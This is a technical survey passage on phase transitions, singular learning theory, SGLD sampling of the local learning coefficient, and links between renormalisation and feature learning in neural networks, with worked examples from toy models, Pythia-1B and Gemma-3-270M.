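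On this reading, the suddenness comes from how accuracy is measured. An answer counts as correct only when its score exceeds all the others, so a circuit can strengthen for a long time before accuracy changes. Smooth progress in a network of one size therefore shows that test accuracy is a poor order parameter. Chen and colleagues found the largest variation in the weights well before the fastest rise in accuracy, which also suggests this. Smooth progress does not rule out a phase transition, however, because every finite system changes smoothly.

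Tanishq Kumar and colleagues (2024) explain the delay as a move from lazy training to feature learning. The network first fits its training examples using its initial features, which work badly on new inputs. It learns better features only later, when its training error is low. In a two-layer network that learned polynomials, they produced grokking without weight decay. They could lengthen or shorten the delay by scaling the network's output, which controls how quickly its features change.

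Useful features appear late in both the lazy-to-rich account and the first-order theory, but the lazy-to-rich account needs no barrier or coexistence. Slow dynamics can be enough, as in the two-weight model of Saxe and colleagues. Grokking may also have more than one cause. The finite-size evidence for a phase transition in modular addition is compatible with smooth feature learning on polynomials, and we can't assume that either result holds for the other task.

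### Abilities that appear suddenly in larger models

Similar disputes have arisen over language models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported tasks on which small models scored near zero and larger ones suddenly did well, and called these abilities emergent. These jumps appear between separately trained models, so the control parameter is scale instead of training time.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the way researchers score answers can create such jumps. Suppose a model must produce an answer several tokens long and gets each token right independently with the same probability. If it earns credit only for a perfect answer, its score is that probability raised to the power of the answer's length.

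| Accuracy per token | Perfect 10-token answers | Perfect 40-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| 80% | 11% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 35% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% |

The accuracy per token can improve smoothly while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that some reported jumps became gradual when they used a score that gave partial credit. The table also shows why a test for phase transitions needs a good order parameter. The curve gets steeper without limit as the answer gets longer, even though the model is the same.

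Later replies narrowed this conclusion. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss on general text instead of their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even when answers were scored continuously. Shengding Hu and colleagues (2024) sampled answers very many times to measure tiny success rates. Small models that seemed to fail completely were improving predictably, though on some tasks the improvement sped up with scale.

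The choice of score explains some of the jumps, but probably not all of them. Neither reply shows that a phase transition occurs, because a threshold in the loss is not evidence that the change sharpens without limit. The models in this dispute are also several generations old.

Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues (2025) proposed a mechanism that could produce a true transition. They trained transformers on an artificial language in which sentences link entities with their properties. Once the models had learned the general structure of the language, their performance on narrower tasks suddenly began to improve. The researchers compared this improvement to percolation, in which separate clusters join into one large network as connections accumulate.

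Suppose there are E entities and K properties, and each possible pair is connected with probability p. An entity has on average pK properties, and each property has about pE entities. Going from an entity to its properties and on to other entities therefore multiplies the number reached by p²EK. If this is less than one, the clusters stay small. If it is more than one, a single cluster can spread through a large part of the graph. The threshold is p = 1/√(EK), and the number of connections at that point is

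pEK = √(EK).

With 900 entities and 400 properties, a large cluster starts to form at 600 connections, out of 360,000 possible pairs. With four times as many properties, this threshold doubles to 1,200. The order parameter is the share of nodes in the largest cluster, and the transition sharpens as the graph grows.

Lubana and colleagues used the comparison to predict how the point of emergence would move when they changed the structure of the data. That is a stronger test than fitting a curve to one set of models. But the theory describes a graph of facts in the training data. It doesn't show that the network stores those facts as a graph, or that natural text has a comparable threshold.

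### What a sharp change tells an interpreter

A sudden rise in test accuracy is a good reason to compare saved copies of a network from before and after the rise. But the relevant structure may have started to form much earlier, as the circuit did in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. A researcher who examined only the steepest part of that network's accuracy curve could mistake the removal of memorised answers for the formation of the circuit.

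If the transition is first-order, averages over neurons can also be misleading. Suppose 10% of the neurons have an overlap of +1 with a feature, another 10% have −1, and the rest have zero. The average overlap is zero, as it was before the feature formed, although a fifth of the neurons now represent the feature. Rubin and colleagues suggest looking for outliers among the neurons instead, which might also reveal that a network is close to grokking.

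Whether a transition gives any warning depends on its type. Lavie and colleagues concluded that a first-order transition gives none, but a metastable network near its spinodal should show growing fluctuations. The early peak in variation between runs that Chen and colleagues observed could be such a warning. But measuring it took 30 runs, and the developer of a large model usually has only one. Hagstrom and Levin point out that warnings of this kind have produced many false alarms in other fields.

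A sharp transition does not by itself show what structure a network has formed. The order parameter that Bi and colleagues used rises when a few directions dominate the activations, whatever those directions represent. It could have the same value in two networks that add with different Fourier frequencies, or in a network that uses some other compact method. Researchers still have to examine a network's features and test them by ablation to find out which algorithm it has learned.

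## Does an ensemble describe the one network that was trained?

Free-energy results concern probability distributions over weights, but interpretability researchers usually study a single network, trained from one random starting point with an optimiser such as Adam. Training stops after a fixed number of steps, possibly far from equilibrium, so the ensemble could give high probability to a solution that training never finds.

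How much this matters depends on which ensemble a researcher means. The literature uses the idea for three different things.

| Ensemble | How researchers obtain it | What it can tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior | Weight every possible setting of the weights by its loss and a prior | Which solution an ideal learner would favour, given n examples |
| Local cloud | Draw weights near one trained network, with a pull back towards it | How tightly the data constrain this particular solution |
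| Seed ensemble | Train many times from different random starts | How often a given optimiser produces each solution |

The three ensembles can differ. Suppose the posterior puts 99% of its probability on solution B, but 80% of training runs end at solution A. A cloud around a network at A contains only variants of A. It can show how tightly the data constrain A, but not that B exists or why most runs end at A.

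The theory of susceptibilities starts from the posterior, but Baker and colleagues estimate them from a local cloud. They do this because they want to study particular checkpoints (saved copies of a network), and because sampling the full posterior would take far too much computation. Estimates of the LLC also use a local cloud. Such measurements don't require training to reach equilibrium, because a valley has the same shape however the network got there. But to explain why training entered that valley, we need the posterior to resemble training, and we can't predict what another run would learn without evidence from other seeds.

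### Polygons in the posterior and in training

The toy model of superposition is small enough to compare an ensemble directly with a trained network. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a version with six features and two hidden dimensions, in which exactly one feature is active in each input.

Many of the model's solutions are regular polygons, with a feature's direction at each corner. A pentagon represents only five of the six features. The sixth feature's bias can take any negative value, and its vector can point in any direction if it is short enough, because the ReLU sets its output to zero. In a hexagon, the data determine the sixth feature's bias and both entries of its vector. Each of these three numbers adds 1/2 to the LLC, which rises from 7 for the pentagon to 8.5 for the hexagon. Another pentagon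 solution outputs a constant 1/12 for the sixth feature. This is the feature's average value, so its loss is slightly lower than that of the first pentagon.

| Solution | Loss | LLC | Cost under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | 3.62 |
| Pentagon with a constant | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 3.63 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 6.38 |

The last column is half the sum of the squared weights. It appears because the prior favours small weights, and the hexagon needs longer vectors. Adding it to the two leading terms of the free energy, the pentagon and the hexagon are equal when

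0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75,

which gives n = 601. Without the prior's contribution the answer would be about 445, so with so few examples the constants matter.

Chen and colleagues then sampled the posterior directly, using ten random datasets for each value of n. The hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. They had derived both LLCs mathematically, without fitting them to the samples, so the result strongly confirms the theory for a Bayesian learner.

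Training with SGD went differently. All the runs used 1,000 examples. Thirty started near a square, and about a quarter of these moved from one known solution to another. Another 400 started from random draws from the posterior for 100 examples. The loss levelled off at values that matched the known solutions, and lower-loss solutions had higher estimated LLCs. The estimates for the most degenerate solutions were negative, which a true LLC cannot be, but their order was right. Some runs went from a square to a pentagon and then to a pentagon with a constant, but Chen and colleagues never saw a run go from a pentagon to a hexagon.

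With 1,000 examples, their formula makes the hexagon about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon. It makes the pentagon with a constant about a thirtieth as probable as the plain pentagon, yet training moved from the plain pentagon to the one with a constant. That move lowers the loss, which is enough for gradient descent, but in the posterior the lower loss outweighs the higher LLC only above about 1,600 examples. Moving to the hexagon would lower the loss much more, but Chen and colleagues point out that a high barrier or a long distance between two solutions can prevent such a move, and that it may be very unlikely at any one step.

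They propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that every transition in training has a counterpart in the posterior at some number of examples. A transition in the posterior need not have a counterpart in training. Their analysis supports the hypothesis for all but two of the transitions they observed. The counterparts of those two would occur with so few examples that the free-energy formula is unreliable.

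The hypothesis is weaker than it may sound, because the counterpart can be a point where one improbable solution becomes more probable than another. By the same formula, the hexagon is already more probable than the pentagon with a constant at about 200 examples, long before the pentagon with a constant overtakes the plain pentagon. The pentagon with a constant is therefore never the most probable solution, although training reaches it. In this model, the posterior gives the right set of solutions and the right general direction, towards lower loss and higher LLC, but it does not predict where a run will stop.

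### The case for studying equilibrium first

Ringel argues that theorists should understand equilibrium before they study training dynamics, because physics far from equilibrium is extremely hard and many equilibrium methods can later be extended to dynamics. He also sees little reason to think that deep learning depends on being out of equilibrium the way life does. Networks often have many more weights than they need to fit their data, so he does not expect them to get stuck for exponentially long times the way a glass does.

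For one training rule the match is exact. In Langevin training, the weights θ follow the gradient of the loss L, shrink through weight decay of strength γ, and receive random noise whose strength is set by a temperature T. After a long enough time their distribution is proportional to

exp(−[L(θ) + γ|θ|²/2] / T).

This is a Bayesian posterior whose prior gives each weight a variance of T/γ. Ordinary SGD has uneven noise, so it is not guaranteed to sample from this posterior.

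In 2021 work that Ringel cites, Chris Mingard and colleagues argued that SGD is nevertheless roughly Bayesian. They compared how often SGD produced each set of answers on test inputs with an estimate of that set's posterior probability, and found a strong correlation. But this is evidence only about outputs, and the two counting transformers that Cui and colleagues trained gave nearly the same answers using different algorithms. A posterior could therefore predict a network's answers well and still mispredict its circuits.

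Solvable attention models give mixed results. When Lavie and colleagues trained a softmax layer to copy the previous token, every run with Adam reached the solution that the equilibrium theory predicted. In the positional-semantic model of Cui and colleagues, training from random weights often missed the solution with the lowest loss, and missed it more often in larger dimensions.

Ringel could reply that the failures come from models with no extra weights. The toy model of superposition has 18 weights, and the student in the positional-semantic model has one trainable vector. Extra weights may open paths around a barrier, so his expectation could still hold for wide networks. But the failures show that researchers need to test it separately for each kind of model.

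### How far the sampler moves the weights

A local cloud avoids the question of whether training reaches equilibrium, but researchers still have to sample it accurately. They usually use SGLD, which takes noisy gradient steps. A standard sampler would also reject some proposed steps to correct the error caused by finite step size. SGLD omits this correction, so its estimates may be biased.

Tests where researchers can check the answer are reassuring. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) compared SGLD with a sampler that includes the correction, on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. Their estimates matched for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. *From Global to Local* (2025) tested several samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, whose exact coefficients are known. The best were versions of SGLD that adapt the step size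 to each weight, as Adam does. Neither test covered a large nonlinear network.

Ji and colleagues examined one trained network, the billion-parameter language model Pythia-1B. They first defined when a disturbed network still counts as the same network. Its accuracy may change by at most two percentage points and its loss by at most 0.1. The KL divergence, which measures how far the new predictions are from the old, may be at most 0.02. No group of weights may move by more than half its typical size.

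They then ran SGLD for 160 steps with the standard software's settings, on five components and on the whole model, at four points in training. The median chain moved the weights by about three times their typical size with a small step size, and by about seven times with a step size ten times larger. None of the 48 chains at either step size ended within the limits.

The noise causes most of this movement. Each step adds noise of variance η to every weight, so s steps move a weight by roughly √(ηs). With η = 0.00001 and s = 160, that is 0.04, which is large compared with a typical weight in this model. The gradient was hundreds of times weaker than the noise in a single step, but its direction stayed consistent across steps, so it fine-tuned the model on the sampled text. In at least 21 of the 24 cases, the average loss fell below its starting value, which made the estimated LLC negative.

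A stronger pull towards the trained weights does not solve the problem. On its own, a pull of strength γ keeps each weight within about 1/√γ of its trained value. Ji and colleagues calculate that limiting the movement to 5% of a weight's typical size would require a γ of about 700,000, whereas the standard value is 100. With γ at 700,000, the pull is so much stronger than the gradient that the draws are the same as if the network had no loss.

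These results come from short chains on one model and one task, so they do not show that the draws in earlier work on small transformers had the same fault. Researchers can check for it by measuring how much the predictions change along the chain.

### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues replaced SGLD with random displacements that they kept only if the network stayed within the limits. This let them test whether the geometry of the weights matches what each part of the network does. Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and a feedforward block, or 144 components in all. Its developers released 154 checkpoints from different stages of training.

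The task was to close nested brackets of four types, where each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. A program would solve this with a stack, a list that grows with every opening bracket and shrinks with every closing one. After training, the model's top prediction was the correct closing bracket in 59.5% of cases. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first in 86% of cases.

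Ji and colleagues identified the circuit through interventions, without using any geometry. Its 26 components encode the brackets, update the stack, read off the type that needs closing, choose the matching bracket and shape the final prediction. When they removed the directions that encode the stack from the components that write to it, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is strong evidence that the model uses the stack, and the geometric measurements can be checked against this independent result.

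At every checkpoint, they ablated each component and measured its causal effect as the resulting change in the model's predictions. They also measured the Fisher trace, the sum of the curvatures in all directions of the component's weights. The trace is proportional to the average change in the predictions when those weights move slightly at random. A component that contributes more to the predictions should score higher on both measures.

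They compared the changes in the two quantities between neighbouring checkpoints, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The median partial rank correlation was 0.51, where 1 means the adjusted changes have the same order and 0 means no association. The correlation was positive for 97% of the components. For the 33 components they measured again on new strings, the median was 0.55 on both the original and the new strings.

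Much of this agreement comes from a trend shared across the model. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own causal effect with the median effect across all components, the correlation was still 0.50. With the effect of another component chosen at random, it was 0.26. For 82% of components, the trace correlated better with the component's own effect than it typically did with another component's, so the trace contains some specific information. But a researcher could not conclude from a rise in one component's trace that the component was joining a circuit, because the whole model might be changing.

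A related measure, the gain Fisher, is the curvature of the loss as the component's output becomes slightly stronger or weaker. It was much more specific to the component. Its changes correlated at 0.97 with the component's own effect and at only 0.12 with the median effect. However, ablation reduces the same output to zero, so the gain Fisher is close to a small version of the ablation it predicts. After Ji and colleagues adjusted for the gain Fisher, the correlation for the Fisher trace fell from 0.51 to 0.07.

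Measurements of single components also missed redundancy. The eight heads in the first layer can partly replace one another, so ablating all of them together does far more damage than you would expect from ablating each one separately. The sum of their Fisher traces correlated at 0.71 with the sum of the separate effects, but at only 0.03 with the effect of ablating them together.

At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues also compared the components with one another. The rank correlation between a component's estimated LLC and its causal effect was 0.64 on the bracket strings, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where they had not identified a circuit. When they disturbed all weights by the same absolute amount instead of in proportion to their size, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.56. The estimates therefore depend on the choice of units, although the true LLC does not.

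### Whether the learning coefficient adds to ordinary curvature

According to singular learning theory, the LLC should differ from measures of curvature because the loss can eventually rise in directions that have no curvature, as w⁴ does from w = 0. If such directions mattered near the trained weights, the loss there would depart from its quadratic approximation. In Pythia-1B, the median discrepancy was only 0.65% when each weight moved by about 10% of its typical size. In a separate check with a low sampling temperature, terms beyond the quadratic changed the LLC estimate by a median of 0.03%. Within the limits of these tests, the estimate therefore depended almost entirely on the Fisher spectrum, the list of curvatures in all directions.

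The LLC still summarises that list differently from the trace, because at low temperature the estimate counts the directions steeper than a threshold, whereas the trace adds up the steepness of every direction. Ji and colleagues give the example of a model whose output has mean sθ and variance 1, with θ trained to the value 1. The loss is s²(θ − 1)²/2, so the LLC is 1/2 for any positive s. Setting θ to zero raises the loss by s²/2, which is 0.005 for s = 0.1 and 50 for s = 10, so θ's influence can grow ten-thousandfold without changing the LLC.

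The bracket circuit gave a similar result. Across all components, changes in a component's count correlated at 0.40 with its own causal effect and at 0.13 with the median effect, so the count was more specific than the trace. But for the 26 circuit components, the correlation with their own effects was only 0.09, compared with 0.47 for the others. The count is therefore least useful for circuit components, which an interpreter most wants to follow. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component gains influence mainly along directions that the data already constrain.

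The count also did not level off as the threshold was lowered. Two successive tenfold reductions each raised it about fourfold, and the next two raised it about sevenfold and eightfold. Saying that the data constrain a certain number of directions in a component is therefore incomplete without the threshold.

Ordinary SGLD measures something beyond curvature because it leaves the region where the quadratic approximation holds. In a sweep over all components and checkpoints, with a much weaker pull than usual, its estimates correlated at 0.50 with the quartic part of the loss, which grows as the fourth power of the displacement, and at −0.07 with the Fisher trace. The quartic part mostly follows a trend across the whole model and does not indicate what a component does. The SGLD estimates also rose as the model learned to represent the distance to the last open bracket, with a correlation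 of 0.46. This correlation fell to 0.02 between neighbouring checkpoints, so the estimates did not show when the representation formed.

When Ji and colleagues disturbed two components together, they found a small sign of useful geometry beyond the Fisher information. A measure of how one component alters the network's response to the other correlated at about 0.15 with the extra effect of ablating both, compared with 0.05 for control pairs. This measure is separate from the LLC.

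All of this comes from one model and one artificial task. The samplers also became unreliable at the lowest temperatures, where directions like w⁴ might matter more. In Hoogland and colleagues' small regression transformer, the LLC showed stage boundaries that the total curvature and the largest curvatures did not. This is compatible with the Pythia-1B findings, because neither measure counts directions of moderate steepness. The regression transformer has only about 50,000 weights, so researchers could compute its whole Fisher spectrum throughout training and check whether a simple count shows the same boundaries.

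## Does coarse-graining recover the features a network uses?

Supporters of renormalisation argue that coarse-graining could show what a network's weights represent, because the features that survive it should be the ones the network uses. The learning coefficient and the Fisher information do not show this. According to the review *Machine Learning for Quantum Matter* (2020), Cédric Bény made one of the earliest links between renormalisation and deep learning in 2013, when he showed that a renormalisation scheme from quantum physics could be converted into a learning algorithm. Another attempt to link the two, in 2014, used an early type of deep network.

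### Boltzmann machines and Kadanoff's scheme

*An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (Mehta and Schwab, 2014) compares renormalisation with the training of restricted Boltzmann machines. Such a machine has visible spins v, which hold the data, and hidden spins h, with connections only between the two groups. Each joint state has a probability proportional to exp(−E(v, h)). Training adjusts the energy function E to minimise the KL divergence between the distribution of the data and that of the visible spins. In a deep network of this kind, the hidden spins of one machine are the visible spins of the next.

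Kadanoff had proposed a renormalisation scheme that also adds hidden spins. If H(v) is the energy of the original spins, a function T(v, h) couples the hidden spins to them, and summing over v gives the energy H′ of the coarse description:

exp(−H′(h)) = Σ_v exp(T(v, h) − H(v)).

The scheme is exact if it satisfies the trace condition,

Σ_h exp(T(v, h)) = 1 for every v,

because exp(T) is then the probability of h given v. Mehta and Schwab set T = H − E. The two H terms cancel, which leaves exp(−H′(h)) = Σ_v exp(−E(v, h)). The coarse spins therefore have the same distribution as the machine's hidden spins.

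The algebra is correct, but it holds for any E, even that of a machine with random connections, which fails the trace condition. The algebra therefore does not show that training finds the hidden spins a physicist would keep. The trace condition does not guarantee this either, because it holds even when a coin toss decides each coarse spin and the coarse spins contain no information about the original ones.

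Mehta and Schwab's experiments were more suggestive. For the chain of spins, they built a network by hand that reproduces the rule tanh K′ = (tanh K)², without training it. For a two-dimensional magnet slightly above its critical temperature, they trained a stack with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 spins. Each hidden spin became coupled mainly to a compact block of spins in the layer below, and the blocks grew with depth, although the architecture did not specify which spins were neighbours. This looks like Kadanoff's blocking of spins, but they did not measure critical exponents or check how the couplings changed from layer to layer.

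### The dispute over the mapping

The mapping became very influential, according to *Machine Learning for Quantum Matter*, but in 2016 Henry Lin and Max Tegmark objected that a coarse description can preserve the free energy and still get the original distribution wrong.

Preserving the free energy does not guarantee that the distribution of the visible spins is preserved, as an example with one visible spin shows. With H = 0, the spin points up half the time and the partition function is 2. We can add an independent hidden spin, an extra energy of ln 3 whenever the visible spin points down, and a constant that brings the partition function back to 2. The free energy is then unchanged, but the visible spin points up 75% of the time.

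Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, agreed that preserving the free energy is not enough and said they had never claimed it was. Their mapping relies on the trace condition, which such examples violate. In the single-spin case, the sum is 1.5 when the visible spin is up and 0.5 when it is down. They also conceded that one equation in their original paper wrongly presented the two conditions as equivalent, and called the error a typo.

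The reply answers the counterexample, but the exact mapping still differs from real training. *Neural Monte Carlo Renormalization Group* (2020) points out that a Boltzmann machine generally cannot satisfy the trace condition. Kadanoff's method enforces the condition throughout and uses its adjustable parameters to improve an estimate of the free energy. Training a Boltzmann machine uses all of its adjustable parameters to fit the data.

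*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016), the later version of the critics' paper, makes a different objection that matters more for interpretability. Physicists coarse-grain to predict particular large-scale quantities. To predict whether a liquid will burn someone's finger, they can replace the positions of its molecules with a temperature. Ordinary training of a Boltzmann machine has no such target, so nothing in it favours large-scale features.

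Lin and colleagues illustrate this with artificial images whose statistics depend on a few parameters. One parameter, y₂, controls how sharply the brightness can curve. Averaging over blocks of 2 × 2 pixels divides y₂ by four, so after five rounds it is about a thousandth of its original size. A network that has to distinguish images by their large-scale statistics can ignore y₂. But if two classes of image differ only in y₂, coarse-graining removes the difference the network needs to tell them apart.

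### Specifying what the features must predict

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, defined an objective for the training. Their method takes a small block of a system and looks for the summary of it that has the most mutual information with everything beyond a surrounding buffer zone. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

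Suppose two spins always agree with each other but are unaffected by anything else. Their mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69, and they have none with any distant spin. In the chain at K = 1, a spin has mutual information of only 0.03 with the spin five places away. A machine trained to reproduce the data has to model the pair because its correlation is so strong, but a method that selects for information about distant regions drops the pair and keeps the chain.

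For blocks of four spins in the two-dimensional magnet, the method recovered Kadanoff's block spin, which depends equally on all four. Repeated coarse-graining located the critical temperature to within 1%. A harder test was the dimer model, which consists of all the ways to cover a grid with dominoes. Its correct large-scale variables are patterns that behave like electric fields. The method found these fields and did not pick up the pairs of correlated spins that Koch-Janusz and Ringel had added as noise. A Boltzmann machine trained in the usual way learned filters orthogonal to the correct ones. Koch-Janusz and Ringel concluded that such training does not generally perform renormalisation.

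Coarse-graining can recover the features a network uses in some cases. *Neural Monte Carlo Renormalization Group* fitted filters by KL divergence and normalised them so that the trace condition always held. On the two-dimensional magnet, the first step gave a thermal exponent of 1.000, closer to the exact value of 1 than the 0.975 given by the usual majority rule. The magnetic exponent was 1.894, further from the exact 1.875 than the majority rule's. On a small grid, the filters also reached the highest possible mutual information with their surroundings. Fitting the data and predicting distant regions therefore lead to similar features for the magnet, but not for the dimers.

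Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, put the idea on firmer ground. They studied summaries that minimise

I(block; summary) − β I(summary; environment),

where I is mutual information and β sets the value of information about the environment. When β is small, the best summary is empty. In the chain at K = 1, each unit of information kept about a spin provides at most (tanh 1)¹⁰, or 0.066, units about a spin five places away. Keeping anything is therefore worthwhile only when β exceeds about 15. As β rises further, new features enter at separate thresholds. Gordon and colleagues proved that, for a wide buffer, the first feature to enter is the one renormalisation ranks as most relevant. Calculations on a narrow strip of the two-dimensional magnet agreed closely, and there the feature was the magnetisation.

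The proof covers physical systems with short-range interactions and shows how to find the features a physicist would keep, once someone has specified what those features must predict. It doesn't show that a network trained for another purpose keeps the same features. *Short sighted deep learning* (2020) still judged that any connection between renormalisation and deep learning needed more work. For a language model, an analyst could use the model's output in place of the distant spins, but would then need new evidence that the method works.

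### Kernel eigenvectors in networks with known features

A more direct test is to take a trained network whose features researchers already know and check whether a coarse-graining method finds them. Jennifer Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, did this with a kernel calculated from the trained network itself, the empirical neural tangent kernel. For a network with a single output f and weights W_μ, it is

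K(x, x′) = Σ_μ (∂f(x)/∂W_μ)(∂f(x′)/∂W_μ).

Two inputs have a large kernel value if small changes to the weights tend to move both outputs in the same direction. For N inputs, the kernel is an N × N table, and each eigenvector assigns one number to every input. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the candidate features. In the lazy regime, this kernel determines what the network learns, but Lin's networks were outside that regime, so applying the kernel to them is conjectural.

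The first version of the paper reported that the top eigenvectors recovered both rare and common features in the toy model of superposition. The later version starts with a two-layer network that adds two numbers, a and b, modulo 29. There are 28 Fourier patterns in each of a, b, a + b and a − b, with a sine and a cosine for each of 14 frequencies. The eigenvalues formed two plateaus of 56, each followed by a steep drop. Lin measured the overlap between a plateau's eigenvectors and a set of patterns by adding up their squared inner products. A perfect match scores 28. The first plateau scored 27.5 for the patterns in a, and the second scored 26.5 for those in a + b, while random vectors scored about 1.8.

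The first match existed before training because of how the inputs encode the two numbers, so it provides little evidence about learning. The second match developed as the network learned, and it grew fastest near the start of grokking.

A small transformer provided a stricter test, because it uses only a few frequencies and these depend on the random seed, so the symmetry of the task alone could not have determined which ones to pick. In the run that Lin analysed, the transformer used two frequencies, and the top five eigenvectors of the kernel for the output weights scored 3.97 out of 4 for the patterns in a + b at those frequencies.

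These scores compare whole subspaces, so they do not show that each eigenvector is a separate feature. Eigenvectors of a kernel are also perpendicular across the dataset, while real features often overlap. If one feature is present in 25% of inputs and another in 5%, always together with the first, their cosine similarity across the dataset is 0.45, so they cannot both be eigenvectors.

Lin then applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a language model with 270 million parameters, using 1,024 short passages from simple stories with labels for the grammar of the next word. For each label, Lin took the best of the top 25 eigenvectors from each of 18 layers and compared it with the best principal component of the activations, chosen in the same way. Lin used half the passages to choose the candidates and the other half to test them. The score is the probability that a passage with the label ranks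 above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Property of the next word | Kernel eigenvector | Principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Determiner | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The eigenvectors did better than principal components on 13 of the 14 properties. The comparison may favour the eigenvectors, since the labels describe the next word and the kernel depends on how the model predicts that word, while principal components use only the activations. Lin did not compare them with an SAE, because the dataset was probably too small to train one. Lin stresses that the results are correlations, and that nobody has shown that changing an eigenvector's direction inside the model would change the model's behaviour.

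### A grammar with known levels

Modular addition has known features but no hierarchy of scales. In 2023 Francesco Cagnetta, Leonardo Petrini and colleagues introduced the random hierarchy model, which generates data with both. The model replaces a class label with a short group of symbols, then replaces each symbol with a group of lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. Each symbol has m possible replacements, which work as synonyms, and no two symbols share a replacement.

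With groups of two and three levels, each input has eight symbols and results from seven choices of replacement. If there are ten classes and m = 4, the grammar produces 10 × 4⁷, or 163,840, different inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep convolutional networks needed a number of training examples proportional to

(number of classes) × m^L,

which is 640 here. All synonyms for a symbol have the same statistical association with the class, so a network can group them once it has enough examples to distinguish that association from chance. At about the same number of examples, the networks' internal representations stopped changing when the researchers swapped one synonym for another.

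This is good evidence that a trained network can coarse-grain its data. The network drops the choice between synonyms, which is irrelevant to the class, and keeps the higher-level symbol. The test was favourable, though, because the main networks had filters that matched the groups in the data, and real data do not come with a matching architecture.

### Diffusion models and a critical noise level

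Antonio Sclocchi, Alessandro Favero and Matthieu Wyart used the same grammar in 2024 to study diffusion models. They added noise to an example, let an ideal denoiser reconstruct it, and checked which of the original features returned. Reconstructions kept the original class up to a critical noise level, then abruptly lost it. Low-level features disappeared gradually, so a reconstruction from above that level could belong to a new class but still contain pieces of the original example.

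A simplified grammar shows how one change can be abrupt and the other gradual. Suppose every symbol has three parts, any two readable parts are enough to identify it, and one is not. If a fraction p of the parts is readable, the fraction of identifiable symbols one level up is

p′ = 3p² − 2p³.

| Level | Light noise | Critical noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input symbols | 60% | 50% | 40% |
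| One level up | 65% | 50% | 35% |
| Three levels up | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Five levels up | 97% | 50% | 3% |

The formula has a fixed point at 50%, and a small deviation from it grows by a factor of 1.5 at each level, which makes the deviation "relevant" in the renormalisation sense. As the grammar gets deeper, the change at the top becomes sharper without limit, as it should at a phase transition, while the share of readable input symbols still falls smoothly with the noise. If the grammar allowed nearly every combination of parts, the third part could not be inferred from the other two and there would be no threshold.

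Sclocchi and colleagues tested the prediction on ImageNet photographs. They added noise, denoised the images with a diffusion model that had no information about their class, and compared the results with the originals using the layers of a separate image classifier. As the noise increased, similarity declined smoothly in the early layers, which respond to fine details, but dropped sharply around one noise level in the deepest layers.

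A second paper in 2024, with Noam Levi, extended the test to text. In the grammar, replacing a high-level symbol changes all the input symbols below it, so changes should come in connected chunks that are largest near the transition. The researchers found this peak in chunk size in both photographs and text. This supports the idea that real data have a hierarchy, although other hierarchical models might predict a similar peak. It is weaker evidence about the features inside the network, because any sufficiently accurate denoiser would produce these outputs, whatever internal variables it used.

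### Data without a natural cutoff

The grammar has a definite number of levels, but real data may not. Ari Brill's percolation model, published in two papers in 2024 and 2025, treats data points as sites on a high-dimensional lattice that join at random into clusters. A network has to learn the clusters largely separately. Brill's model is meant to describe data in general, whereas the percolation model of Lubana and colleagues describes a graph of entities and properties.

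Near the threshold where a giant cluster first appears, the share of points in clusters of more than s points falls as 1/√s. Raising the cutoff from 100 points to 10,000 therefore reduces this share only tenfold. Clusters occur at every size, with no gap between important and unimportant ones. Above the threshold, one giant cluster dominates, and learning resembles mapping a continuous surface, so Brill treats features as a learned coordinate system for the data.

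If language is near the threshold, a larger SAE should keep finding new features, and no dictionary size will be the right one. Leask and colleagues found new entries in larger dictionaries, which is consistent with this prediction. But Brill trained regression models on simulated clusters to test predictions about scaling laws, and did not check whether networks learn the predicted features.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

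Coarse-graining in two steps should give the same result as doing it in one. In the chain of spins, removing every second spin twice gives the same coupling K′ as removing three out of every four at once, with tanh K′ = (tanh K)⁴. Separately trained SAEs of different sizes have no such relation, because the small dictionary is not calculated from the large one. Even two dictionaries of the same size can differ if their random seeds differ.

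Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, come closer. They nest several dictionaries inside one another, and the training loss includes a reconstruction error for each:

loss = Σ_k ‖x − x̂_k‖² + sparsity penalty,

where x̂_k uses only the first k entries. The early entries therefore have to give a usable description on their own.

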